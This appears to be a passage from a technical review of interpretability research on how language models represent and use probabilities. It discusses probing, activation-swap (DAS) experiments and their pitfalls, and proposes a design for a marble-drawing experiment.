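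To change a belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the hidden states of 500 examples with a strong belief about one preference, such as a dislike of long flights. They then moved the hidden states halfway towards this average in eight consecutive layers, at 33 tokens starting with the feedback on the fourth round. The score is the average of how often the recommendation changed to the right flight when it should have and how often it stayed the same when it should have. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5.

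Editing layers 18 to 25 gave a score of 0.77 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.52 in the answer-trained model. A random vector of the same length barely changed the Bayes-trained model's answers. Editing a single token in one layer had no effect, so the belief seems to be spread over many tokens, as in the coin records.

In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but editing it there no longer changed the recommendation. The edits were made at tokens near the feedback, and attention had probably already carried the belief to the answer position, so the recommendation could still have depended on it. Similarly, a search for a stated probability could find that the probability is readable at the number's token in every layer but controls the answer from there only in the early ones.

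Exchanging beliefs between the models showed that both the beliefs and how the models used them mattered. With averages from the Bayes-trained model, the answer-trained model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77. Tsvilodub and colleagues also decoded each model's beliefs with a probe and calculated the best flight from them. This raised agreement with the ideal assistant by 2 points for the Bayes-trained model and 9 for the answer-trained one. The answer-trained model seems to encode information that it doesn't fully use in its recommendations, though part of the improvement may come from the probe, which was trained on the ideal assistant's beliefs.

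The results are weaker in other models. Editing beliefs partly worked in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly at all in Qwen-2.5-7B, where decoding the beliefs improved both versions by about the same amount (7 and 6 points). The task also ends in a choice of flight, so a successful edit shows that the belief affects the choice, but not that it produces the right probability.

### One change, two predictions

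A belief about a hidden cause should affect every prediction that depends on it. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested this in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The training sequences consisted of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol represented a cause, which was plus or minus with equal probability. The other two represented its effects, and each matched the cause with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the set of symbols.

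Take the 80% set. After one plus effect, the cause is plus with a probability of 80%, so its log odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A second plus effect doubles the log odds to 2.77, which is a probability of 94%. If the cause is plus with probability P, the other effect is plus with probability

0.5 + (2 × 0.8 − 1)(P − 0.5).

This gives 68% when P is 80% and 76% when P is 94%. An edit that raises the belief about the cause from 80% to 94% should therefore raise the prediction for the unseen effect from 68% to 76%.

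Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction that separates evidence for plus from evidence for minus, and added different amounts of it to the hidden state after the attention step. The predictions for the cause and the unseen effect moved together, closely following the relation that Bayes's rule requires. They followed it most closely when the effects depended most strongly on the cause. A similar experiment could test whether a single edit changes both the next-token probability and the probability the model states.

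The value along this direction is positive, negative or zero, and is about the same after one plus effect as after two, so the direction doesn't hold the full probability. The difference between 80% and 94% comes mainly from the final rescaling step, which enlarges the logit gap because the hidden state is shorter after two symbols than after one. If a language model treated a stated probability this way, a subspace could hold only which outcome is more likely, and the length of the whole hidden state would determine how much more likely it is. Swapping the subspace would then transfer the favoured outcome but not the size of its advantage.

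For one set of symbols in each network, training never included predictions of the cause after both effects. The networks still updated in the right direction, but after two matching effects the log odds fell short of the correct value. Mohammadpour and Franke note that their results don't transfer directly to large models.

### Event probabilities from the axioms of probability

All these probes and interventions rely on knowing the correct belief. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to find probabilities in hidden states without that knowledge, using only the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 1.

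They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct for the probability of dice events, such as rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and of their opposites, such as rolling any other number. For each question, they saved the last token's final hidden state (the embedding). They then trained a separate network to compress each embedding into ten numbers and rebuild it, with the added condition that changing the sign of the first number, z, and keeping the other nine the same should produce a match for the opposite event's embedding.

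The log odds of an event behave this way. For example, probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6 have log odds of −1.61 and +1.61. Zhu and colleagues therefore read z as log odds and converted it to a probability.

The table compares these recovered probabilities with the ones Gemma wrote, using 480 new events and their opposites. Incoherence is the average distance from 1 of the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite.

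| Source of the probability | Incoherence | Correlation with the true chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Written, then rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the written ones but no more accurate. Dividing each pair of written answers by their sum achieved the same without using the model's internals. Still, the method found a number that tracks the true chance fairly well without being given any correct probabilities, so the embeddings must contain information about that chance.

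This information may still be linear even though the linear probe failed. The probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, which is easy with 3,584 weights and only 3,456 embeddings. *Pretty Linear Liars* predicts that irrelevant, low-variance directions will dominate in this situation, so a ridge probe might have done much better.

Coherence is weak evidence that Gemma itself has coherent beliefs, because the training method imposes coherence. The rule also doesn't fix the scale of the log odds, z. If z satisfies the rule, so does 5z, but log odds of 0.85 mean a 70% chance and log odds of 4.25 mean almost 99%. Zhu and colleagues had to set the scale through their training settings, so the rule alone couldn't show whether the model represents a calibrated 70%.

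The recovered probabilities also correlate strongly with the written ones (0.90). The embeddings come from just before Gemma writes its answer, so z may largely reflect the number in that answer. In that case, z would provide little evidence about how the model would draw an outcome from the same die.

Zhu and colleagues leave interventions to future work. One test would be to change z from −1.61 to +1.61, rebuild the embedding and put it back into the network. If z controls the answer, the written probability should rise from about 17% to 83%. But editing the final hidden state would affect only the next token, so this result wouldn't show that the network had used z to compute its answer. Showing that would require finding a similar quantity in an earlier layer and changing it there.

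## When a learned subspace misleads

DAS learns directions in a network's activations along which swapping values between inputs changes the answer as a causal model predicts. A successful swap shows that such directions exist, but the network may not use them in normal runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this can happen and found a case in GPT-2.

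### How a swap can open an inactive pathway

Makelov and colleagues call a direction in the hidden state disconnected if it varies between prompts but no later part of the network responds to it. They call a direction dormant if later parts would respond to it but it hardly varies between prompts. Swapping either direction alone does nothing, but swapping a mixture of the two can change the answer.

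We can adapt their example to a stated probability. Let x be the log odds of heads given in the prompt. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the logit gap between heads and tails is

2h₂ + h₃.

The gap equals x, so this network is calibrated. Neuron 3 carries the probability to the output, neuron 1 is disconnected, and neuron 2 is dormant because it is always zero.

The base prompt gives heads a 30% chance (x = −0.85) and the source prompt a 70% chance (x = 0.85), so the two states differ by (1.7, 0, 1.7). We swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of neurons 1 and 2. The difference has a component of 1.7/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (0.85, 0.85, 0) to the base state.

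| What is swapped | New state | Logit gap | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.85, 0, −0.85) | −0.85 | 30% |
| Neuron 1 | (0.85, 0, −0.85) | −0.85 | 30% |
| Neuron 2 | (−0.85, 0, −0.85) | −0.85 | 30% |
| Neuron 3 | (−0.85, 0, 0.85) | +0.85 | 70% |
| The mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0.85, −0.85) | +0.85 | 70% |

The mixture gives exactly the right probability without intervening on neuron 3. It uses the difference in neuron 1 to set neuron 2 to 0.85, a value that neuron 2 never has in a normal run. This happens for every pair of stated probabilities, so testing on new pairs wouldn't reveal the problem.

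### The case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences that stop just before a recipient's name. In one example, Mary and John visit a store and John then gives something away, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that later heads use this to pick the recipient. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

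They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names, once among the 3,072 neurons inside this block and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The block converts its neurons into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space are disconnected from its output. This let them split the learned direction into a disconnected part and a connected part and swap each separately. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later layers, so there they replaced the disconnected directions with those that the three main name-picking heads do not read.

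The table shows how far each swap reduced the logit gap between "Mary" and "John". At 100% the gap closes, and above 100% it reverses. The share of answers that changed to "John" is in brackets.

| What is swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% (0%) | 124% (55%) |
| Learned direction | 47% (4%) | 141% (75%) |
| Connected part only | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63%) |
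| Disconnected part only | 0% (0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

The block behaves much like the three-neuron network. The learned direction has a clear effect, but removing its disconnected part eliminates most of it. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthens the preference for "Mary". When Makelov and colleagues gave the block random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. These tests used names, objects and a sentence template that were absent from training, so the effects weren't limited to the training prompts.

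The direction in the residual stream looks genuine. It works almost as well without its disconnected part. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the names, compared with around 0.03 for two random directions.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that normal hidden states also vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part. Neuron 3 in the three-neuron network has a large disconnected part even though it is the one neuron that carries the probability. Only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects that network's output, so neuron 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part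 (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the connected part moves the logit gap by only 0.34 instead of 1.7, so the test would reject neuron 3.

This counterexample works only if the connected part keeps its length of 0.45. Swaps normally use directions of length one, and rescaling the connected part to that length makes it move the gap by the full 1.7. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, which is wrong for this network. The rescaled test doesn't help here, though, because the misleading mixture's connected part also points along (0, 2, 1), so the mixture passes. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs and a connected part can still be inactive.

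Wu and colleagues also regard the 4% of changed answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components share the task, so a component that removes half of the logit gap matters. The logit gap is the better measure for work on probabilities, because reducing the average gap of about 3.3 by 47% lowers the probability of "Mary" over "John" from 96% to 85% without changing the answer.

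Wu and colleagues' third objection is to an experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They are right that such a direction is weak evidence of how the network stores facts, because it only has to produce the source's answer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names.

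The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order and got an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. Geiger, who introduced DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

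They still disagree about what the direction in the block means. The block could contain two subspaces that both carry the order of the names but cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same effect. Wu and colleagues would count a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure. The disagreement matters less for tracing a miscalibrated answer, because a pathway with no net effect in normal runs can't explain the network's answers in those runs.

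### When part of a state has a larger effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, since all information at a position passes through it. But even there, swapping their learned direction had a larger effect (141%) than swapping the whole state (124%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that if the logit gap is roughly linear in the hidden state, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the gap in the opposite direction.

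Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the logit gap, which is (0, 2, 1) in the three-neuron network. Swapping along a direction d changes the gap by

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

This is largest when d points halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

(|w||Δ| + w · Δ) / 2.

In the three-neuron network, the largest effect from swapping along a single direction is 3.54, about twice the 1.7 from swapping the whole state. That swap would raise the probability of heads from 30% to 94%, although the probability in the source prompt is 70%. The standard DAS loss, which rewards certainty, would be lower for this direction than for neuron 3.

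Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excessive effects in real models. In one test, they ran DAS on the last hidden state before the output as Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review. Swapping the learned direction moved the log odds 3.0 times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. A squared-error loss that targeted the effect of replacing the input brought the ratio close to 1 across 14 models. At most sites in earlier layers, the standard loss also produced larger effects than swapping the whole state, including at some sites where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. Restricting the search to the residual stream is therefore not enough to prevent these excessive effects.

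Training DAS to match a target distribution removes the reward for overshooting, but to find the variable the network uses, the target should be the network's own output on the source prompt. Suppose the network gives heads 97% when that prompt says 70%. If we train DAS to produce 70% instead of 97%, it may find a direction that corrects the error, and we would learn little about what the network normally does.

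### Maps that can fit any network

DAS rotates the hidden state, swaps some coordinates and rotates it back. In principle, any reversible map could replace the rotation, including a complicated non-linear one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any causal model of a task fits any network that meets these conditions:

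- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has room for the causal model's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly speaking, a map this flexible can work as a lookup table. Each input has its own hidden state, so the map can distinguish every pair of prompts and output a state that produces the answer the causal model predicts for the swap. The map then implements the causal model, while the network itself may do something entirely different.

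To see how flexible the map has to be in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment by Geiger and colleagues on networks that compare two pairs of objects. The IIA fell in the third layer when the map was a rotation. It was close to 100% in every layer when the map was a reversible neural network, and exceeded 80% even in untrained networks. On the names task, the most flexible map reached almost 100% in Pythia-410M at every stage of training, including before it started. The theorem applies only to networks that can do the task, so it doesn't cover the results from untrained networks.

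The flexible maps also had limits. One causal model, based on the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small. On the names task, the map failed when the test names differed from the training names, as a lookup table would.

The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary DAS, because a rotation can't represent an arbitrary lookup table. In Pythia-410M, IIA with a rotation tracked the model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself.

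*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features so that together they act like a variable in the causal model. With a linear map more flexible than a rotation, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A search restricted to linear maps could miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that there was no known example of such a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is only weak evidence that none exist, since most researchers have searched with linear maps.

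### One subspace for paintings, beliefs and memories

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) provides a good test of how much to trust a linear subspace that only DAS can find. Its prompts describe an object that has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation. Steele, Wen and Han ran DAS at the object's last mention to find a subspace that controls which of the two colours the model gives. The table shows how often a swap in Qwen2.5-3B produced the intended colour.

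| What is swapped | Intended colour |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 58% |
| The difference between the average states for the two contexts | 58% |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 88% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 97% |
| DAS, 4 dimensions | 100% |

The random baseline is high, so only the margin above 58% is evidence for a special subspace. Steering with the difference between the averages didn't work either. It produced the intended colour 48% of the time, while 20 random vectors of the same length produced it between 16% and 58% of the time.

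Steele and colleagues trained an eight-dimensional subspace on hypothetical statements and found that it also worked in the other contexts, where it produced the intended colour in 81–85% of cases, compared with 28–38% for a random subspace of the same size. They rescaled these results so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means full control. The scores were 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B, all above the 0.7 threshold they had set in advance. A four-dimensional subspace did about as well.

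These results are good evidence against overfitting, since a lookup table for hypothetical statements shouldn't work on beliefs or memories. The subspace also seems to select a colour already in the prompt rather than insert a new one. When the source and base prompts used different colours, the output switched to the base prompt's other colour, and the source's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases.

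But transfer doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, since the mixture in the three-neuron network worked for every stated probability, and the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block worked with new names and a new template. It is also a reason for caution that the hand-built direction failed. That direction captures how the hidden states normally differ between the two contexts, so if the model uses this difference to distinguish the contexts, swapping it should have some effect. A less worrying explanation is that irrelevant differences between the prompts dominate the averages, much as irrelevant directions can dominate a probe that fails to steer.

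Steele and colleagues describe the learned subspace as "on-manifold", meaning the swapped states resemble normal ones. The training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss measures only whether the model gives the intended answer. Comparing the effect of a subspace swap with that of a whole-state swap, and checking the swapped states directly, would help settle the question.

A DAS subspace can depend closely on the answer used to train it. In a further experiment, the prompt gave a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained on the reported colour changed that colour every time but never changed the recipient. A subspace trained on the recipient changed the recipient every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

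### Controls for a DAS search

Each of these disputes suggests a control, and each control can reveal a different error.

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test on new templates and new values | The subspace fits only its training prompts |
| Swap random subspaces of the same size | Almost any disturbance changes the answer |
| Run the same search on an untrained network | DAS can produce the effect without a learned mechanism |
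| Use as few dimensions as possible | Irrelevant directions, or too much freedom to fit the data |
| Swap the whole state at the same site | The learned effect is larger than the network's own |
| Compare swapped states with normal ones | The swap activates a dormant direction |
| Compare the subspace with one from another method | The result depends on the DAS training objective |

Catching some errors requires several of these controls. The mixture in the three-neuron network uses one dimension, works on new values and has exactly the same effect as the whole state. But checking neuron 2 would reveal the error, because that neuron's value is normally zero.

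In a large network, such a change is easy to miss. If a hidden state has a length of 100 and a swap moves it by 2 along a perpendicular dormant direction, the cosine between the old and new states is 0.9998, so they look almost identical. But if normal states vary along that direction with a standard deviation of only 0.01, the swap has moved the state by 200 standard deviations. Comparing the states along individual directions is therefore better, especially along the directions that the logit gap is most sensitive to. An unusual state is a reason to look for a dormant pathway, but it doesn't prove there is an error, because a swap deliberately combines content from two prompts.

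Agreement between DAS and another method is most informative when the other method doesn't train on swaps, because it is less likely to share DAS's bias toward large effects. Examples are Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the later heads' attention and the agreement between DAS and the ridge probes in *Pretty Linear Liars*.

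## A test for the marble task, worked through

Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no study that applies DAS to a probability stated in a prompt. The closest, *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models stated rates, but it changed hidden states only in prompts that listed tosses, and only by steering and copying. This section therefore describes a design for such a study. Its numbers are predictions or made-up examples unless they come from a named study.

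### The variable and its target

The base prompt describes a bag of 30 red and 70 blue marbles, and the source prompt a bag of 80 red and 20 blue. The simplest causal model has one variable, the chance of red:

P = red count / (red count + blue count).

It outputs red with probability P. If we run it on the base with P taken from the source, it gives red a probability of 80%, so the logit gap between red and blue should be

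ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39.

The correct gap for the base is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the swap should raise the gap by 2.23.

The size of this change matters because many other variables would also make red more likely. The table shows the effect each would have if the rest of the network were calibrated.

| What the subspace holds | Logit gap after the swap | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of red | +1.39 | 80% |
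| Which colour is ahead | +0.85 | 70% |
| The blue count | +0.41 | 60% |
| The red count | +0.13 | 53% |
| How certain the answer is | −1.39 | 20% |

The table omits the difference between the counts because both bags hold 100 marbles, so the difference also predicts 80%. The predictions differ if the source has 8 red and 2 blue marbles. The chance of red is still 80%, but a difference of 6 in a bag of 100 means 53 red and 47 blue, or a 53% chance. A subspace that holds both counts would still predict 80%. A source that states an 80% chance without giving any counts could distinguish it from a subspace that holds the probability.

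*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) illustrates why a changed answer isn't enough. In one example, a multimodal model must carry out two steps, and the second adds 3. The intermediate value is 2 in the base and 12 in the source, so the answer after a swap should be 15, whereas the source's own answer is 11. The study tested 16 pairs of prompts at eight depths and three positions. Thirteen answers changed, but none to the predicted value.

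A swap can also have a real effect without changing the answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and changed the activation of a single neuron. On one new prompt, the edit still shifted the log odds between candidate numbers, but the model answered 17 every time. In another test, they decided in advance to treat log-odds changes of 0.05 or less as unresolved. For the marble task, the threshold could be based on how much rewording the prompt changes the gap, since a swap that moves the gap by less than that is hard to interpret. *Same Answer, Different Future* used the average difference between four wordings of the same prompt.

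### Two requests after the same description

Each bag needs two prompts that begin with the same description of the marbles and differ only at the end. The sample prompt asks for the colour of one random draw, and the report prompt asks for the chance of red as a percentage.

A token can't attend to later tokens, so the hidden states up to the end of the description are identical in both runs. If the network has computed the chance of red by then, it has done so in both. Any difference between reporting and sampling must arise after the request begins. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* compared two such requests, without looking at hidden states. Given statistics on hospital staff, Llama-3.3-70B assigned 99.96% probability to the correct answer for the chance that a worker had anxiety, 11%. When it continued a conversation based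 on the same statistics, it justified calling anxiety the most common condition, although burnout was more likely, at almost 15%.

When a bag holds 100 marbles, a model can report 80% by copying the number 80 from the prompt. The report prompts should also use bags such as 12 red and 28 blue (30%) and 24 red and 6 blue (80%), so that copying a number doesn't give the right answer.

Before any search, the experimenter has to confirm that the model reports these chances correctly but samples from them poorly. Steele and colleagues couldn't interpret their test of reporting against reasoning in Pythia-2.8b, because that model didn't apply the rule in the prompt even without an intervention. The two colours also need to receive most of the model's probability, and Lovering and colleagues suggest that the split between them becomes meaningful when their total is above about 75%.

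### Which answer should the swap produce?

DAS learns its directions from the answers that a causal model predicts, so the causal model has to describe the network. The calibrated model above doesn't describe a miscalibrated network even before a swap. Suppose the network stores only which colour is ahead, with a logit gap of +5 when red is ahead and −5 when blue is. It gives red a probability of 99.3% for the source and 0.7% for the base. Swapping the stored colour from the source into the base would make the network give red 99.3%, but the calibrated model predicts 80%.

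Training towards the correct 80% can create a behaviour that the network lacks. Suppose the hidden state has two neurons. The first equals the logit gap, and the second is always zero and affects nothing. The base state is (−5, 0) and the source state is (5, 0).

| Direction swapped | New state | Logit gap | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 0) | +5 | 99.3% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 4.8) | +1.4 | 80% |

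Swapping the direction the network uses, (1, 0), gives a cross-entropy loss of 1.01 against an 80/20 target. The tilted direction transfers only 64% of the difference and gives the lowest possible loss, 0.50. DAS would therefore select the tilted direction, and the result would look like a calibrated chance of red. However, the network stores a yes/no value and never produces 80% by itself.

Sources with 60 or 90 red marbles would reveal this error, because the tilted direction gives 80% for both. But this check can fail in a larger network. Suppose another neuron holds the correct log odds but doesn't affect the output. A two-dimensional subspace could then feed this value to the output through a dormant direction. As long as the base is always the 30/70 bag, the subspace could give the right probability for every source in which most marbles are red.

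A better check uses a base and a source with the same chance of red, such as 80 red and 20 blue marbles in one and 8 red and 2 blue in the other. If the subspace holds only the chance of red, the swap changes nothing and the network still gives red 99.3%, whereas the calibrated causal model predicts 80%. No subspace can resolve this conflict, because the causal model is wrong about the network's ordinary behaviour. Training towards the correct chance can show whether the later layers can produce 80%, but not what the network normally computes.

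To find what it normally computes, the target should be the network's own answer. The obvious choice is its output on the source prompt, but if the source names the colours in a different order, that output also includes the effect of the order. It is better to run the network on a third prompt, which has the base's wording and the source's numbers. The loss over N pairs is then

L(Q) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ*(y) ln p(y | baseᵢ, h'ᵢ),

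where y is red, blue or any other token, pᵢ* is the network's distribution on the third prompt, and h'ᵢ is the hidden state after the swap. Including the other tokens prevents the search from getting the ratio of red to blue right while moving most of the probability elsewhere.

This target barely distinguishes between bags when the network is nearly certain. If its logit gap is 5.0 for an 80/20 bag and 5.6 for a 90/10 bag, the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.6%. Mixing up the two bags adds only about 0.001 to the loss. The squared error between the logit gaps is 0.36 for the same mistake, so the experimenter should at least score the subspaces by squared error, and perhaps train them on it too.

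The experimenter also needs a causal model that fits the network's errors. Sasaki and colleagues first fitted formulas to their model's preferences and then used DAS to look for the variables in those formulas. For the marbles, a simple formula is

gap = c + α ln(red / blue) + βs,

where s is +1 if red is ahead and −1 if blue is. A calibrated network has α = 1 and c = β = 0, while the made-up network above has β = 5 and α = c = 0. Real models may lie in between. In the length comparisons by Sasaki and colleagues, adding the signs of the number and unit differences explained 44% of the variation in preferences that the correct margin had left unexplained.

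On report prompts, a model that reports well gives the correct number, so the correct answer and the network's own answer don't conflict. DAS can therefore learn a subspace for the chance of red on these prompts with an ordinary calibrated causal model. The experimenter then swaps this subspace in the sample prompts, without further training. If the swap also changes the sampled answer, reporting and sampling share a representation of the chance. The training never involved a sampled colour, so it couldn't have created the calibrated draw that the test is supposed to detect.

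These three targets answer different questions, and a study could use all of them. But to explain the network's errors, it should mainly target the network's own answer and use the report subspace to test whether the size of the chance is available.

### From reporting to sampling

The content swapped into a sample prompt can come from another sample prompt or from a report prompt. A swap from another sample prompt tests whether the chance of red is present when the model samples. A swap from a report prompt tests whether the later layers could use the chance if they had it. The two source runs have identical hidden states before the request, so the choice between them matters only at later positions.

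The size of the effect needs a scale. Steele and colleagues scored transfer between contexts on a scale from 0, the effect of a random subspace, to 1, the trained subspace's effect in its own context. Reports and draws are different kinds of answer, so the top of the scale here should instead be the effect of a subspace trained on sample prompts. Let D be the average change in the sample prompt's logit gap in the predicted direction. The score is then

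transfer = (D_report − D_random) / (D_sample − D_random),

where D_sample is for a subspace trained on sample prompts with the network's own answers as targets. A score of 1 means that the report subspace moves the sampled answer as far as a subspace trained for that purpose. If the sample-trained subspace has hardly any effect, the denominator is close to zero and the score means nothing.

A report subspace near the end of the prompt may hold the number to be written instead of the chance of red. To check this, the experimenter can ask for the chance of blue in the 30/70 bag, then swap in the subspace's value from a prompt that asks for the chance of red in the 80/20 bag. If the subspace holds the chance of red, the written answer should change from 70% to 20%. If the answer becomes 80%, the subspace holds the number to be written. The same check is useful at earlier positions, where the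 network may have computed the chance of whichever colour came first.

We don't know how much transfer to expect. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, steering the next toss hardly changed the written estimate in Llama-3.1-8B. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, it moved the estimate by about half the difference between the estimates for the natural records. Those tests measured transfer from sampling to reporting, using steering vectors from lists of tosses, but their results still make it risky to assume that one subspace controls both answers or that one model's result holds for another.

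### The size of the chance or only the likelier colour

The source with 80 red marbles isn't enough to tell a strong exaggeration from a simple yes/no comparison. Adding two more sources, one with 60 red and 40 blue marbles and one with 90 red and 10 blue, makes it possible to tell them apart. Red marbles outnumber blue in all three, so a subspace that holds only the likelier colour must give the same result each time.

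The table shows the gap after a swap into the 30/70 base for three made-up networks, with the probability of red in brackets.

| Source | Chance used correctly | Chance used, but gap tripled | Only the likelier colour used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.41 (60%) | 1.22 (77%) | 5 (99.3%) |
| 80 red, 20 blue | 1.39 (80%) | 4.16 (98.5%) | 5 (99.3%) |
| 90 red, 10 blue | 2.20 (90%) | 6.59 (99.9%) | 5 (99.3%) |

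The two miscalibrated networks differ little on the 80/20 source but by 22 percentage points on the 60/40 source. Bags close to an even split, such as 51 red and 49 blue, are therefore the most useful for telling the networks apart, and a test should include many of them.

Equal gaps in the last column could also come from a readout failure, where the subspace holds the size of the chance but the sampling run loses it later. To check this, the experimenter can make the same swap at the end of the description and ask the model to report the chance. If the reported chance changes to 60%, 80% and 90%, the cause is a readout failure. If the report depends only on which colour is more likely, the subspace lacks the size, though another part of the hidden state may still hold it.

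### Crossing colours, order and numbers

In the prompts so far, red comes first in both bags, so a subspace for the chance of the first colour would work as well as one for the chance of red. The subspace could plausibly encode the chance of the first colour, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stores which of two numbers is larger by their position in the prompt. Four source prompts separate the two variables, again with "30 red and 70 blue" as the base.

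| Source | Chance of red if the subspace holds red's chance | Chance of red if it holds the first colour's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80 red and 20 blue | 80% | 80% |
| 20 blue and 80 red | 80% | 20% |
| 80 blue and 20 red | 20% | 80% |
| 20 red and 80 blue | 20% | 20% |

A subspace for the first colour's chance could still be part of the mechanism. The experimenter would need to rename the variable and add a later step to the causal model, in which the network looks up which colour comes first. A source with green and white marbles would then be a good further test, because it has a chance for the first colour to transfer but none for red.

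The same four arrangements also measure biases before any intervention. For a bag with 70 marbles of one colour and 30 of the other, let the logit gap always be red minus blue. Then:

- The effect of the counts is half the difference between the average gap when red has 70 marbles and when it has 30. It should be 0.85.
- The effect of the order is half the difference between the average gap when red comes first and when blue does. It should be zero.
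- The preference for the word "red" is the average of all four gaps, which should also be zero.

These estimates assume that the three effects are additive. If they aren't, for example because the language model follows the counts only when red comes first, the causal model also needs a variable for the order.

The answer tokens can cause a similar confusion, because a subspace late in the network may only raise the logit of "red". Samanta and colleagues had their models answer with A or B and swapped which letter meant heads. For the marbles, the base could define A as red while the source defines A as blue. A subspace for the chance of red should then raise the probability of A, while one that holds the source's answer letter should raise the probability of B. Models can also prefer one letter, so the experimenter would have to swap the letters in both prompts.

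Sasaki and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 new ones, with equal numbers of swaps that should and shouldn't change the answer. A marble study could generate as many examples from templates. It should use some bags, colours and wordings only in the final test, and run the usual controls with random subspaces, whole hidden states and an untrained network.

### What the four failures predict

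The table shows the clearest version of each failure. "Graded" means that the 60/40, 80/20 and 90/10 sources have different effects, in the right order.

| Failure | Swap at the end of the description | Last position of the sample prompt, by layer | Report subspace in sample prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | No subspace for the chance, though the counts may be there | No graded effect in any layer | No graded effect from sample runs; content from report runs may work |
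| Routing | Graded effect on the report, but not on the sample | No graded effect in any layer | Same as for computation |
| Readout | Graded effect on the report; wrong or no effect on the sample | The content is graded from some middle layer on, but the logit gap doesn't follow it correctly | Wrong effect or none, even with content from report runs |
| Competition | Graded effect on the report, and the sample's gap moves by 2.23 | The gap moves by 2.23 from the layer where the chance arrives | The gap moves by 2.23, while a preference for a word or position remains |

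In a competition failure, a strong bias toward "red" can keep its probability near 100% both before and after a correct swap, so the swap's effect may be visible only in the logit gap.

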